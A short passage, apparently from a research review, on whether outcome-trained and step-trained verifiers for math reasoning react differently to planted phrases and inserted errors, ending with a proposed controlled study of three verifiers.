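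Xu and colleagues come closest to filling that gap with their two verifiers, an ORM and a PRM. The two reacted almost alike to every change, but the PRM's sampled labels also measure future success, so the comparison can't show how a verifier trained on labels of whether each step is valid would have reacted. Lightman and colleagues trained verifiers on outcome and step labels for the same solutions, but tested them only by the answers they selected.

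No published study seems to have run tests like these on verifiers that differ only in their training labels. Such a study would train three verifiers from the same base model on the same solutions, one with outcome labels, one with sampled labels and one with human step labels. If reversing a planted phrase or inserting a fluent error hurt only the outcome-trained verifier's performance, the labels would be responsible. If all three did equally badly, the more likely cause would be the base model or the solutions they share.
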